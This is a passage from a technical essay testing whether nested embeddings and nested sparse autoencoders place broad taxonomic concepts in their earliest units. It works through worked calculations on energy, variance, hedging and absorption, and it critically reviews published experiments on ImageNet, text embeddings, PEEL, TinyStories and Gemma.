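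If siblings have similarity $s$ and cousins have similarity $c$, the top split has eigenvalue $1 + s - 2c$ and each lower split has eigenvalue $1 - s$. The top split's eigenvalue is larger exactly when siblings are more similar to each other than cousins are ($s > c$).

The same holds for deeper trees with regular branching. If $P$ is the number of items, $D$ the number of levels, $M_k$ the number of nodes at level $k$, and $q_k$ the similarity of two items whose closest common ancestor is at that level, then the eigenvalue for level $l$ is

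$$\lambda_l = P \sum_{k=l}^{D-1} \frac{q_k - q_{k-1}}{M_k}, \qquad q_{-1} = 0$$

(The paper prints $l$ in place of $k$ inside the sum, which doesn't give the right values for the four items.) A broader split includes every term of the narrower splits below it, plus some of its own. If similarity rises with each step towards a closer common ancestor, all the terms are positive, so the broader split always has the larger sum. Saxe and colleagues generate data of this kind by passing each property down a tree, with a small chance of flipping on every branch.

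Real data need not have that pattern. Suppose the data also include detailed anatomical measurements on which the canary and the salmon take opposite values and both plants score zero. Suppose also that these raise each animal's similarity to itself by 0.55, to 1.55, and lower the similarity between the two animals by 0.55, to 0.05.

| Distinction | Original eigenvalue | After adding the measurements |
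|---|---|---|
| animals against plants | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| canary against salmon | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| oak against rose | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The first unit now separates the canary from the salmon, and the second separates animals from plants. The taxonomy and the frequency of each item are the same as before, and only the amount of variance has changed. An experiment like this one could therefore test whether variance, rather than taxonomy or frequency, determines which unit comes first.

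A middle level can also come first. Suppose there are two types each of chair, lamp, car and bus. The two chairs have a similarity of 0.8, a chair and a lamp −0.3, and any piece of furniture and any vehicle 0.1, with the same pattern among the vehicles. By the same rule, the distinction between furniture and vehicles has an eigenvalue of $1.2 - 0.4 = 0.8$, the distinction between chairs and lamps has $1.8 + 0.6 = 2.4$, and the distinction between the two types of chair has 0.2. Saxe and colleagues propose such negative similarities as one way the basic level described by Rosch and colleagues could gain its advantage. A nested representation of these items would separate chairs from lamps, or cars from buses, before it separated furniture from vehicles.

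### Coverage is only part of a category's strength

Saxe and colleagues also work out how strong a category must be for a network to find it in noisy data. Suppose $K_o$ of $N_o$ items belong to the category and share $K_f$ of $N_f$ features. Members have each of these features with probability $p$, while the background rate is $q$. The category's coherence is

$$C = \frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)} \cdot \frac{K_o K_f}{\sqrt{N_o N_f}}$$

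In large data sets, the network begins to recover the category only when $C$ exceeds 1. Because the formula multiplies items by features, a narrow category with many shared features can be more coherent than a broad one with few. With 1,000 items, 1,600 features and the first fraction set to 1, a category of 40 items sharing 40 features has a coherence of 1.26, so the network can learn it. A category five times as large, with 200 items sharing five features, has a coherence of only 0.79, so the network cannot separate it from the noise.

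A unit may not match any category in the taxonomy either. In another example with the same four organisms, Saxe and colleagues add one property, bright colour, that the canary shares with the rose. The two broadest modes barely change, but the lower two no longer separate bird from fish and tree from flower. One now groups the canary with the rose and the salmon with the oak. A unit that encodes this distinction could not be scored by taxonomy depth.

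For embeddings, much depends on what the network has to predict. The four-item example used properties, which animals share with one another, but class labels don't overlap. If a linear network receives each item as a separate input and has to predict a separate label for each, any two labels are equally dissimilar, so every mode has the same strength and broad splits have no advantage. The labels in an ordinary image classifier don't supply a hierarchy either, because confusing two breeds of spaniel counts as no less wrong than confusing a spaniel with a lorry. If the classifier's first block nevertheless separates animals from vehicles, the likely reason is that photographs of animals resemble each other, or that eight units can't easily separate a thousand classes.

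### One sparse latent for two concepts

In a sparse dictionary, concepts differ in how often they occur and also in how strongly they activate. Suppose a latent tracks one concept perfectly, its direction is perpendicular to all others, and the concept is present with probability $p$ and strength $m$. Using the latent then removes squared error of

$$E = p\,m^2$$

on average. This is its energy. If the first block has room for 2,048 such latents, the reconstruction error from that block is lowest when it contains the 2,048 concepts with the most energy. A general concept is at least as frequent as any concept beneath it, but it can still have less energy if its activation is weak.

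David Chanin, who studies failures of sparse autoencoders, gave a counterexample in a discussion of nested dictionaries. A parent concept appears in 30% of inputs with strength 2, and its child appears in 15% with strength 10. Their energies (frequency times squared strength) are $0.3 \times 2^2 = 1.2$ and $0.15 \times 10^2 = 15$, so the child should come first even though it is half as frequent. Chanin added that real language models may never contain such a pair.

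The best single latent can be calculated for this case. Assume that the child never appears without the parent, that their directions are perpendicular, and that there are no bias terms and no sparsity penalty. For a direction $d$ of length 1, the best activation on an input $x$ is $d \cdot x$, and the squared error removed is $d^{\top} M d$, where $M$ is the second-moment matrix, the average of $xx^{\top}$. With the parent listed first,

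$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.3 \times 2^2 & 0.15 \times 2 \times 10 \\ 0.15 \times 2 \times 10 & 0.15 \times 10^2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.2 & 3 \\ 3 & 15 \end{pmatrix}$$

The diagonal contains the two energies, and the other entries reflect how often the concepts occur together. The best direction is the eigenvector with the larger eigenvalue. The eigenvalues add up to 16.2 and multiply to 9, so they are 15.62 and 0.58, and the eigenvector for the larger one is (0.20, 0.98). Both of its entries are positive, so the activation is never negative and the usual cut-off at zero has no effect.

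If both strengths are 1 instead, the matrix has entries 0.3, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15, and the best direction is (0.85, 0.53).

| | Strengths 2 and 10 | Strengths 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy of parent, child | 1.2, 15 | 0.30, 0.15 |
| Cosine of best latent with parent, child | 0.20, 0.98 | 0.85, 0.53 |
| Error left by a pure parent latent | 15 | 0.15 |
| Error left by a pure child latent | 1.2 | 0.30 |
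| Error left by the best latent | 0.58 | 0.057 |

A cosine of 1 means two directions coincide, and a cosine of 0 means they are perpendicular. In the first case, the latent is almost entirely the child. In the second, it is mostly the parent but contains a good deal of the child, which leaves less than half the error of a pure parent latent. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) named this blending "hedging" in *Feature Hedging* and also found signs of it in dictionaries trained on language models.

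Their toy experiment agrees with the calculation. A parent was present on 25% of inputs and a child on a fifth of those, both with strength 1. The single trained latent's cosine with the child was about a quarter of its cosine with the parent. The matrix predicts a ratio of 0.24, or 0.25 after allowing for the bias their decoder could learn.

Blending may not be a mistake. When half of all animals in the data are dogs, the average animal is partly a dog, and the (0.85, 0.53) latent points almost exactly at the average of the inputs that contain the parent, so it could reasonably serve as a prototype of the category. However, its activation is 1.38 when the child is present and 0.85 when only the parent is, so anyone who reads it as a pure "animal" unit will conclude that a dog is more of an animal than a cat is.

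### What the second latent and the sparsity penalty change

A nested dictionary also has to reconstruct the input from longer prefixes. In the counterexample, suppose the first latent points along (0.20, 0.98) and the second along the perpendicular direction (0.98, −0.20), which is close to the parent's. When the parent occurs alone, the second latent has an activation of 1.96. When the child is also present, the best activation would be slightly negative, so the latent stays at zero. With equal weights on the two prefixes, the total loss is within 0.001 of the theoretical minimum. The second latent therefore represents the general concept, but it fires only when the specific concept is absent. This is absorption, and it occurs here without any sparsity penalty.

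The common L1 penalty, which adds $\lambda$ times the activation to the loss, makes the first latent even more specific. It shrinks each activation by $\lambda/2$ and sets any activation smaller than that to zero. The first latent's activation is 0.41 when only the parent is present and 10.2 when the child is also present. A $\lambda$ slightly above 0.8 therefore reduces the activation to zero when only the parent is present, but hardly changes it when the child is present too.

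The penalty can also reverse an order that energy would have set. A latent that tracks one concept of strength $m$ now lowers the loss by

$$p\,(m - \lambda/2)^2$$

provided that $m$ exceeds $\lambda/2$. Take a parent with probability 0.3 and strength 1, and a child with probability 0.05 and strength 2. Their energies are 0.30 and 0.20, so the parent comes first without a penalty. At $\lambda = 1$ the gains are 0.075 and 0.113, and the child comes first. If the strengths are equal, the penalty reduces both gains by the same factor and the more frequent concept stays ahead. A fixed limit on active latents, such as BatchTopK, keeps the largest activations and should likewise favour strong concepts over frequent ones.

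The penalty does not reliably remove the blend. Chanin and colleagues found that raising the penalty made no difference when the child occurred only with the parent, because adding some of the child to the parent latent doesn't make that latent fire on any more inputs. When the child occurred on 10% of inputs without the parent and 20% of those with it, the blend was visible at a penalty coefficient of 0.001 but gone at 0.1. With concepts that tended not to occur together, the latent took on a negative amount of the second concept, and the penalty again didn't help.

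The weights on the prefixes affect the result here, unlike in the linear autoencoder. Chanin and colleagues trained a dictionary on a parent with three children, using one short prefix that contained only the first latent. With no weight on this prefix, the parent latent showed absorption, and with a very large weight, it mixed in the children. At a weight of 0.25, against 1 for the full dictionary, the two effects roughly cancelled and the latents were nearly pure. They also show that a single weight can't always balance every pair of concepts. The first latents of two nested dictionaries trained on the same activations could therefore differ in purity only because their designers chose different weights.

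### The conditions for general concepts to come first

For a parent $A$ and a child $B$ with constant strengths and perpendicular directions, the best single latent without a penalty leans towards the parent exactly when the parent has more energy, which means

$$\frac{m_B}{m_A} < \sqrt{\frac{p_A}{p_B}}$$

In the counterexample, the child is five times as strong as the parent, which exceeds the limit of $\sqrt{2}$ (about 1.4). A child that is a hundred times rarer than its parent would have to be more than ten times as strong to come first. The rule therefore favours general concepts most clearly when the two are far apart in the hierarchy, as "animal" and "spaniel" are, and least when nearly every case of the parent is also a case of the child.

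Most autoencoders can also add a constant to every reconstruction, and PCA subtracts the average. Variance then replaces energy, and the condition becomes

$$p_A(1-p_A)\,m_A^2 > p_B(1-p_B)\,m_B^2$$

If the two concepts have equal strengths, this holds exactly when $p_A + p_B < 1$. Concepts in a large dictionary are usually rare enough to satisfy this condition, but a very common parent may not be. For example, a parent present on 90% of inputs has a variance of 0.09, while a child present on 45% has a variance of 0.25. A concept that applies to every input at the same strength has no variance and is absorbed into the constant, so the most general concept in the data may have no unit.

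For a linear model to order a whole hierarchy from general to specific, under the regular branching that Saxe and colleagues assume, items must be more similar the closer their common ancestor is. The objective must also include a prefix that ends between the general unit and the specific one, the task must reward the broad distinction, and training must come close to the optimum.

Where these conditions hold within a branch, the general concept comes first because it is more frequent or varies more, and its generality has no separate effect on the loss. Across branches, a deeper concept can therefore come before a shallower one, which the generality reading would not predict. In the small taxonomy used earlier, "dog" lies deeper than "reptile" but covers eight times as many occurrences. At equal strength it has eight times the energy, so a reconstruction loss should put it first. "Reptile"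 would have to be more than 2.8 times as strong as "dog" to come first.

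## Testing embeddings: whether short prefixes hold the broad categories

As the previous section explained, class labels alone don't favour broad categories, but a short prefix may still hold these categories if they are easier to learn than other distinctions.

Take four equally common classes, "spaniel", "terrier", "tanker" and "flatbed", and a first unit that can take only two values. With no information, the cross-entropy is $\ln 4 = 1.39$. A unit that perfectly separates dogs from lorries leaves two candidates and a loss of $\ln 2 = 0.69$. A unit that perfectly separates spaniels and tankers from terriers and flatbeds leaves exactly the same loss. But the two dogs look alike, so the network will probably find the first split much easier. If it gets a share $e$ of images on the wrong side of a split, and its probabilities reflect that error rate, the loss is

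$$\ln 2 - e \ln e - (1-e)\ln(1-e)$$

The loss is 0.75 for the broad split, with 1% of images on the wrong side, and 1.19 for the mixed split, with 20% on the wrong side. The broad split comes first because it follows visual similarity. A split between underwater and dry-land photographs could do just as well if it were equally easy to see, and it would group whales with coral instead of with dogs.

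In retrieval, the usual training task is to find the document that matches a query among many wrong ones. In a batch of 1,000 documents spread evenly over 50 topics, knowing the topic reduces the candidates to 20 and the loss from $\ln 1000 = 6.91$ to $\ln 20 = 3.00$. If engineers fill the batch with wrong documents on the right topic, as they often do to make training harder, knowing the topic helps much less. The content of the first units should therefore depend partly on how engineers choose the wrong documents.

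### The ImageNet superclasses

The claim that short prefixes hold broad categories goes back to a 2022 experiment by Kusupati and colleagues. They chose 30 superclasses from WordNet, such as "insect", "furniture" and "garment", and measured how often their nested image classifier put a photograph in the right one. A 31st option covered everything else.

| Units kept | Correct superclass (%) | Correct class out of 1,000 (%) |
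|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85.57 | 67.46 |
| 16 | 88.67 | 73.80 |
| 32 | 89.48 | 75.26 |
| 128 | 89.97 | 76.46 |
| 2,048 | 90.21 | 76.95 |

Cutting the representation from 2,048 units to 8 lowers accuracy by 9.5 percentage points on the classes but only 4.6 on the superclasses. Kusupati and colleagues concluded that a narrow representation keeps the information needed for coarse classification.

The same pattern appeared in separate models trained at each size without nesting. An 8-unit model of this kind has no later units, so rank can't explain its results. A small representation seems enough to produce the pattern.

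The smaller drop is also partly an effect of the scoring. A superclass score forgives a classifier that mistakes one species of snake for another, so it is higher at every length and has less room to fall. Counting errors removes most of the contrast. Between 8 and 2,048 units, superclass errors fall from 14.4% to 9.8% and class errors from 32.5% to 23.1%, which are reductions of 32% and 29%. If the first eight units held the broad categories and the rest only added detail, superclass errors should hardly have fallen after the eighth unit. (The comparison is rough, because the superclass score covers only a subset of the test images.)

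The superclasses also don't form a single level of generality. The list has "terrier", "hound" and "sheepdog" next to "canine", which includes all three. Some superclasses are also easy for reasons specific to photographs. Eight units were enough to recognise songbirds well, which Kusupati and colleagues attribute to the clear contrast between the bird and its background. Accuracy on garments, by contrast, rose by up to 11% when the representation grew from 8 to 16 units.

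### Cutting ordinary embeddings short

If a short representation keeps broad distinctions simply because it is short, ordinary text embeddings should also keep them when shortened. Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, cut embeddings to their first few units and measured performance on four kinds of task. Classification and clustering need only group labels, while retrieval and similarity rating depend on finer differences between texts.

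Keeping only the first 8 of the 3,584 units in a gte-Qwen2 embedding hardly reduced classification accuracy. Clustering lost about 0.8 points at 128 units. Retrieval was more sensitive, and had already lost about 1.5 points at 512. Keeping randomly chosen units instead of the first ones gave essentially the same results, so the order of the units can't explain why the losses were so small. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) cites a similar finding by Takeshita and colleagues, who randomly removed up to half of the units with little loss in either retrieval or classification.

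Nested embeddings show the same difference between tasks. *KaLM-Embedding-V2* (2025) reports that its nested embeddings work well for classification and clustering with short prefixes but need longer ones for retrieval. Taken alone, these results might look like evidence that nesting puts broad categories first.

The tasks differ in more than generality, though. Many of the classification labels concern sentiment or toxicity, which aren't levels of a taxonomy. Tsukagoshi and Sasano also gave the models a different prompt for each type of task, so the embeddings differed. For gte-Qwen2, the intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many dimensions the data occupy, was about 11 with clustering prompts and 32 with retrieval queries. E5-large, an older and smaller model, was less robust, losing about 13 points on clustering when cut to 128 units.

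Nesting helps when only a small part of the embedding is kept, and Phung and colleagues also see its main advantage there. In *MIC*, Nguyen, Nguyen and Pham (2026) compared nested embeddings with ordinary ones from SimCSE, a standard contrastive method, using the language model BERT for both. On Banking77, a set of customer questions with 77 possible intents, 16 units of the nested embedding scored 46.4, compared with 35.9 for 16 units of the ordinary one. At 256 units the scores were 86.5 and 85.8, and at the full 768 the ordinary embedding scored slightly higher.

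The gain was much smaller on a data set with only six labels, all emotions. The nested embedding scored 27.0 at 16 units and the ordinary one 24.8. If short prefixes favored broad categories, we would expect a larger gain on the coarser labels. But the tasks are different, and the six emotions aren't broader categories that contain the 77 banking intents, so the comparison is only weak evidence against this.

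### PEEL and the shuffled control

A test of rank has to compare the first units of an embedding with other units of the same embedding. *Peeling the Matryoshka*, by Eunchan Kim and Inwhee Joe, makes this comparison and introduces PEEL, a method for building a taxonomy from nested embeddings. Kim and Joe tested Nomic-embed-text-v1.5, jina-embeddings-v3 and Qwen3-Embedding, three retrieval models with different underlying architectures and between 137 million and 600 million parameters.

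The test uses two existing taxonomies, one with 8,033 Wikipedia concepts on three levels below the root and the other with 61 arXiv subject categories on two levels. The score is nearest-neighbour label purity, which is the share of a concept's ten nearest neighbours by embedding similarity that have the same label as the concept at a given depth. If seven of the ten neighbours of "spaniel" are also animals, its purity for the label "animal" is 0.7.

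At each prefix length $k$, the test compared the first $k$ units with two controls. The shuffled control randomly reorders all the units before keeping $k$ of them, which preserves the embedding's content but destroys the order of its units. The other control keeps the last $k$ units. The prefix did better than both controls for all three models, mostly at short lengths.

| Model | Wins over shuffled control, Wikipedia | arXiv | Total |
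|---|---|---|---|
| Nomic | 26 of 30 | 16 of 20 | 42 of 50 |
| jina-v3 | 30 of 33 | 20 of 22 | 50 of 55 |
| Qwen3 | 29 of 33 | 20 of 22 | 49 of 55 |

Each comparison covers one prefix length at one depth. The record understates how well the prefix did, because at full length the prefix and the control contain the same units and have to tie. The totals are consistent with ten or eleven lengths at each of five depths (three for Wikipedia and two for arXiv), which would make five comparisons per model forced ties. If so, apart from those ties, the prefix never lost for jina-v3, and it failed to win once for Qwen3 and at most three times for Nomic.

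Kim and Joe report that, for each model, the probability of such a record arising by chance is below one in a million. Their sign test treats every comparison as independent, but a prefix of 128 units contains the prefix of 64, and all the comparisons for a taxonomy use the same concepts, so the real probability must be higher. Still, three different models agree, which makes the result hard to dismiss as noise.

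To compare depths, Kim and Joe calculated $\eta^2$, the share of a unit's variance that the labels explain, and averaged it over all units.

| Model | Wikipedia, depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | arXiv, depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nomic | 0.058 | 0.159 | 0.364 | 0.039 | 0.122 |
| jina-v3 | 0.067 | 0.181 | 0.400 | 0.078 | 0.205 |
| Qwen3 | 0.043 | 0.131 | 0.337 | 0.039 | 0.131 |

The values rise with depth in every row. Because they average over every unit, however, they contain no information about rank. They also rise automatically with the number of classes. If $N$ concepts have labels from $C$ classes, random labels explain on average a share of

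$$\frac{C-1}{N-1}$$

The Wikipedia taxonomy has 33 classes at depth 1, 875 at depth 2 and 7,124 at depth 3. With 8,033 concepts, random labels would give values of 0.004 at depth 1 and 0.109 at depth 2, so the number of classes alone could account for most of the depth-2 values. At depth 3, random labels would give 0.89, more than twice the reported values, so Kim and Joe can't simply have given each concept one of 7,124 labels. The three class counts and the root add up to exactly 8,033, which suggests that each concept counts as a class at its own level, but they don't explain which concepts then share a label at the deepest level. They acknowledge the unequal class counts and present the values only as a check that the models agree, not as a comparison of effects across depths.

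They also tested whether the embeddings can be used to tell which of two concepts is more general. A score computed directly from the prefixes, without training, picked the more general concept in 69.1% of parent–child pairs and 91.3% of pairs in which one concept was an ancestor at least two levels up. It scored 50.0% on siblings, but this is a weak control because neither sibling is more general, so any score would match an arbitrary answer half the time.

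The embeddings therefore contain information about generality or about something that accompanies it, most obviously word frequency. In the WordNet experiments described earlier, the more common noun was also the more general one in roughly 70% to 80% of pairs. Those experiments used different pairs, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but they show how well a method can do using frequency alone. Frequency differences should also grow with distance in the taxonomy, which could explain the better score on distant ancestors. Kim and Joe report neither a frequency baseline nor a shuffled control for this test, so the test doesn't show that the information is in the first units.

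### What a preference for broad labels would look like

A prefix that beats the shuffled control carries more information about the taxonomy than randomly chosen units do. To support the generality claim, this advantage must also be larger for broad labels than for narrow ones. The main figure in *Peeling the Matryoshka* plots only the deepest level, and the win counts combine all levels, so neither shows whether the advantage is larger for broad labels.

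Even a curve for each depth would be hard to interpret, because narrow purity partly depends on broad purity. In a taxonomy where every concept has one parent,

$$P_{\text{narrow}} = P_{\text{broad}} \times q$$

where $P$ is the purity and $q$ is the share of neighbours in the right broad category that also have the right narrow label. Suppose a prefix can recognise dogs but can't tell spaniels from terriers. It will still improve the narrow score for spaniels, because it removes cats and lorries from the neighbours and leaves fewer wrong candidates.

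The numbers below are invented. They show three possible prefixes of 64 units and a control of 64 randomly chosen units.

| Units kept | Broad purity | $q$ | Narrow purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 64 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| First 64, holding broad categories | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| First 64, more informative about everything | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| First 64, holding narrow distinctions | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

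All three prefixes have a narrow purity of 0.30, so a plot of the deepest level would look the same for each. In the first case, broad purity rises by 0.25 and narrow purity by only 0.10, while the prefix is no better than random units at telling siblings apart. The generality claim requires this interaction between depth and prefix length. In the second case, both purities rise by 0.10 and $q$ improves too, so the first units are more informative, but no more so for broad categories than for narrow ones. The third case contradicts the claim because only the narrow distinctions improve.

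Kim and Joe plot the logarithm of the ratio between the prefix and the control. In the first case that ratio is 1.5 for both broad and narrow labels, so their scale would show no interaction even though the prefix holds only broad information. Comparing the improvement in broad purity with the improvement in $q$ avoids this problem. If the claim is true, $q$ should gain more than broad purity as later blocks are added, until the prefix reaches full length and all differences from the control disappear.

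The prefix won almost every comparison it could have won, including those at shallow depths. This is evidence against the third case, but win counts can't be used to distinguish the first case from the second. The second case would be unsurprising, since the first units enter every term of the nested loss.

### Different prefixes produce different trees

PEEL offers another way to examine the claim, using a probe, a small trained layer that turns each embedding into 128 non-negative numbers. Training on known parent-child pairs pushes each of the parent's numbers to be no larger than the child's corresponding number. An algorithm then builds the tree that violates this rule least. Kim and Joe trained one probe on prefixes of several lengths so they could build a separate tree at each length.

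If short prefixes held the broad categories, the upper part of the tree should already be in place at 64 units, and longer prefixes should mainly add branches beneath it. The trees Kim and Joe obtained from prefixes of different lengths barely overlap. They measured overlap by the Jaccard index, the number of parent–child links two trees share divided by the number of distinct links in the two combined. The index was 0.178 for the trees from 512 and 768 units and 0.018 for those from 64 and 768. Across all the lengths, 99% of concepts changed parents at least once.

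Most links are near the bottom of the taxonomy, but the overall overlap is so low that the top is unlikely to be stable either. Each tree has about 8,000 links, and an overlap index of 0.018 means that the trees for the shortest and longest prefixes share roughly 280 of them. The top two levels of the Wikipedia taxonomy contain 908 concepts, each of which needs a parent. Even if every shared link belonged to those levels, fewer than a third of these broad concepts would have the same parent in both trees.

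Kim and Joe interpret the trees as different but complementary hierarchies. Their example is the "Mathematics" branch, which has one concept under it at 64 units, 19 at 256 and 68 at 768. Every tree contains all the concepts, so the ones added under "Mathematics" were moved from elsewhere in the trees built from fewer units. But the low overlap isn't decisive evidence against the claim, because such trees can change a great deal when the underlying scores change slightly. Each tree's similarity to the correct taxonomy was also nearly constant, at 0.879 for 64 units and 0.906 for 768, on a measure that tolerates wrong individual links.

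### Embeddings trained to follow a hierarchy

Engineers can also build the hierarchy into the loss. In *Hierarchical Level-Wise News Article Clustering via Multilingual Matryoshka Embeddings*, Hanley and Durumeric (2025) trained a 768-unit embedding with a different target at each of three prefix lengths. The training data were pairs of news articles that people had rated as very similar, somewhat similar, somewhat dissimilar or very dissimilar.

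At 192 units, the loss treats every pair as a match unless raters called it very dissimilar, so articles on the same theme should end up close together. At 384 units, only pairs in the two similar grades count as matches, which corresponds to a shared topic. At full length, only very similar pairs count, and these are usually about the same event. An ordinary nested embedding uses the same target at every length.

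Hanley and Durumeric then clustered two other collections, one of news articles grouped by event and one, 20 Newsgroups, of messages grouped by general theme. The scores below are F1 scores for BERTopic, a common clustering method. F1 combines the share of groupings made that are correct with the share of true groupings that are found.

| Units kept | Themes (20 Newsgroups) | Events (news articles) |
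|---|---|---|
| 192 | 0.273 | 0.840 |
| 384 | 0.261 | 0.813 |
| 768 | 0.198 | 0.814 |

The score falls by 28% for themes and by 3% for events from the shortest prefix to the full embedding. The generality claim predicts a difference in this direction, but here the training labels caused it. A longer prefix can be worse at themes because similarity is summed over all the units, so later units that separate events also make articles on the same theme less similar.

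The separation is still incomplete. The shortest prefix was also the best at events, although its loss did not require it to distinguish them. With k-means, another clustering method, the full embedding scored slightly higher than the shortest prefix on events (0.221 against 0.215) but much lower on themes (0.134 against 0.292). Hanley and Durumeric also trained an ordinary embedding from the same base model. It scored 0.274 on themes with BERTopic, and the shortest prefix did no better.

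*Franca* (Venkataramanan, Pariza and colleagues, 2025), a family of image models, builds in a similar order without labels. During training, the model assigns images and image patches to learned clusters, and shorter prefixes have fewer clusters available. Its shortest prefixes outperformed equally short ones from DINOv2, an image model without nested training, but the test used ordinary ImageNet classes and didn't compare broad labels with narrow ones. A coarse-to-fine order in either model would result partly from giving short prefixes coarser targets. Such an order is clear evidence about nesting itself only if every prefix had the same target.

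## Testing sparse dictionaries: whether early latents hold parent concepts

Sparse dictionaries allow a closer test than embeddings because a researcher can often match a single latent to a concept and look up which block it is in. But most studies of nested dictionaries have tested whether a general concept stays intact as the dictionary grows. Their results are only indirect evidence about whether the first latents encode the most general concepts. The more direct comparisons with a taxonomy come from image models.

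### How a general latent gets holes

We can put numbers on the earlier example of absorption, in which a "female names" latent stops firing on "Lily". Suppose a language model represents "Mary" by a direction $a$, which stands for "female", and "Lily" by $a + b$, where $b$ stands for whatever is particular to Lily. The directions $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular and have length 1. Two latents can represent both names perfectly in two ways.

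| | Separate concepts | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of first latent | $a$ | $a$ |
| Direction of second latent | $b$ | $a + b$, rescaled to length 1 |
| Active on "Mary" | first | first |
| Active on "Lily" | both | second only |
| Squared error with both latents | 0 | 0 |
| Squared error on "Lily" with the first latent alone | 1 | 2 |

Absorption uses one fewer active latent whenever "Lily" occurs, so sparsity favours it. Adding a reconstruction loss for a prefix that contains only the first latent penalises absorption. The encoder computes each activation once, before the cut, so the first latent can't be inactive in the full dictionary and active in the short one. If it is inactive on "Lily", the short reconstruction is empty and its squared error is 2 instead of 1. With equal weights on the two losses, absorption can still lower the total loss if it frees a place for a latent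 outside the prefix that reduces the full reconstruction error by more than 1.

The protection also requires the general latent to be in an earlier block than the "Lily" latent, so that at least one prefix contains the general latent without the other. If both are in the first block, every prefix contains both and absorption carries no extra penalty. If the "Lily" latent is in the earlier block, the general latent may fire only when "Lily" is absent, as in the earlier calculation with a strong child. A fall in absorption is therefore indirect evidence that parents precede their children, at least for the pairs that were tested.

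### A planted tree

Bussmann and colleagues first tested nesting on artificial data with known features. They arranged 20 features in a tree, gave each its own direction in a 20-dimensional space, and let a feature occur only when its parent did. Each input was the sum of the directions of the features present, and on average slightly more than one feature was present. They trained an ordinary SAE and a nested SAE on these inputs. Each SAE had 20 latents, so every feature could have its own.

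In the ordinary SAE, a parent's latent became inactive when one of its children occurred. In the nested SAE it stayed active, and each latent's direction closely matched one planted feature. Nabeshima tested a similar tree in 30 dimensions and found that the nested dictionary recovered the true features on most runs. In the other runs, usually one latent, and sometimes a few, got stuck. Re-sorting the latents by their contribution at every batch doesn't seem to explain the success, because Nabeshima's dictionaries recovered the true features about as often without it.

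Nesting can therefore keep a parent concept whole, but these results don't establish where in the dictionary the parent ends up. The published comparison pairs each planted feature with the best-matching latent, regardless of that latent's position.

The tree is also an easy case for the generality reading. All the planted features have about the same strength, so a parent has at least as much energy as any of its children, and ranking features by generality, frequency or energy gives the same order. A tree with weak parents and strong children would separate energy from the other two. The root, which is present in every input, doesn't count as a feature, so the most general node has no latent.

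### "Female words" in a model of children's stories

Nabeshima next looked for absorption in a small four-layer language model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple English stories for children. Nabeshima first trained ordinary dictionaries of increasing size, from 30 to 10,000 latents. In the dictionary with 300 latents, one latent fired on "she", "her", "girl" and female names. The most similar latent in the dictionary with 1,000 often did not fire on "Lily" and "Sue", which had their own latents in that dictionary.

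Nabeshima then trained an ordinary dictionary and a nested one, each with 25,000 latents and about 30 active per token. He searched both for the old "female words" latent. The closest match in the ordinary dictionary fired only on variants of "she". The nested dictionary had a latent whose activations correlated at 0.98 with the original, as well as separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue".

This example was hand-picked, but a broader comparison mostly supported it. Nabeshima matched every latent in the small dictionaries to its most correlated counterpart in each large one and averaged the correlations. The nested dictionaries had higher averages at most points in the network, especially when the small dictionary was very small. The exceptions were the activations before the first block and the output of the first attention layer.

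The test treats a concept as general if a small dictionary has a latent for it. But a small dictionary tends to contain the concepts with the most energy, whether or not they are general, so recovering its latents shows only that the nested dictionary keeps the highest-energy concepts. The "female words" latent isn't a clean taxonomic category either, since the rarer words it fired on included "pink" and "doll" as well as "queen" and "aunt".

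The 0.98 correlation also doesn't show where the latent is in the dictionary, since a match near the end would have scored the same as one near the start. The argument for an early position again depends on the mechanism, because a latent without a prefix boundary separating it from the name latents would have had little protection from absorption.

### First letters in Gemma

In the largest language-model test, Bussmann and colleagues trained their dictionaries on layer 12 activations from Gemma-2-2B, using 500 million tokens of text. To measure absorption, they trained a simple classifier for each letter to find the direction in the model's activations that encodes "starts with this letter". They then identified the latents that track this property and counted how often those latents failed to fire on a word starting with that letter while a latent specific to that word fired instead.

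| At 40 active latents per token | Nested SAE | Ordinary BatchTopK SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

The second row shows a related problem, feature splitting, in which several narrow latents replace one general latent. Nesting nearly eliminated both problems but made reconstruction slightly worse. The two kinds of SAE were trained on the same data in the same order, and the difference in absorption is too large to dismiss as an accident of training.

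Bussmann and colleagues also varied the number of prefixes. With three prefixes, the first block grew from 2,048 latents to 8,192, and absorption increased. With ten, the block shrank to 384 latents and absorption fell slightly, but the language model performed markedly worse on the reconstructed activations. The argument about boundaries predicts this pattern, because more and earlier boundaries leave fewer parents in the same block as their children. In another variant, they stopped the losses of longer prefixes from adjusting earlier blocks. This reduced absorption further when few latents were active, but lowered scores on several other tests.

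The evidence that first-letter latents come before word-specific ones is therefore fairly good but indirect. Bussmann and colleagues used the whole dictionary in the main tests and didn't report which block each first-letter latent was in, though this would be easy to look up.

This result may not support the generality claim, because first-letter properties are broad but not abstract. "Starts with E" is also far more frequent than any single word that starts with E, so the result would look the same if early latents held frequent properties, whether abstract or not.

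Other tests of the same dictionaries cover more meaningful concepts without arranging them by level, so they do not measure whether a parent concept comes earlier than its child. In one, Bussmann and colleagues chose the most informative latent for each of 35 yes-or-no tasks about topics such as professions, sentiment and programming languages. The nested dictionary did better than all the others when few latents were active. They also tested dictionaries on models trained only on board games, where researchers know which features of the board matter, and found no significant difference between nested dictionaries and others.

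### Blocks and the tree of life

In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) compared blocks directly with a taxonomy. They trained a nested SAE on embeddings of photographs from iNaturalist, a collection of images of organisms labelled by species. They chose five prefix lengths to match the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families.

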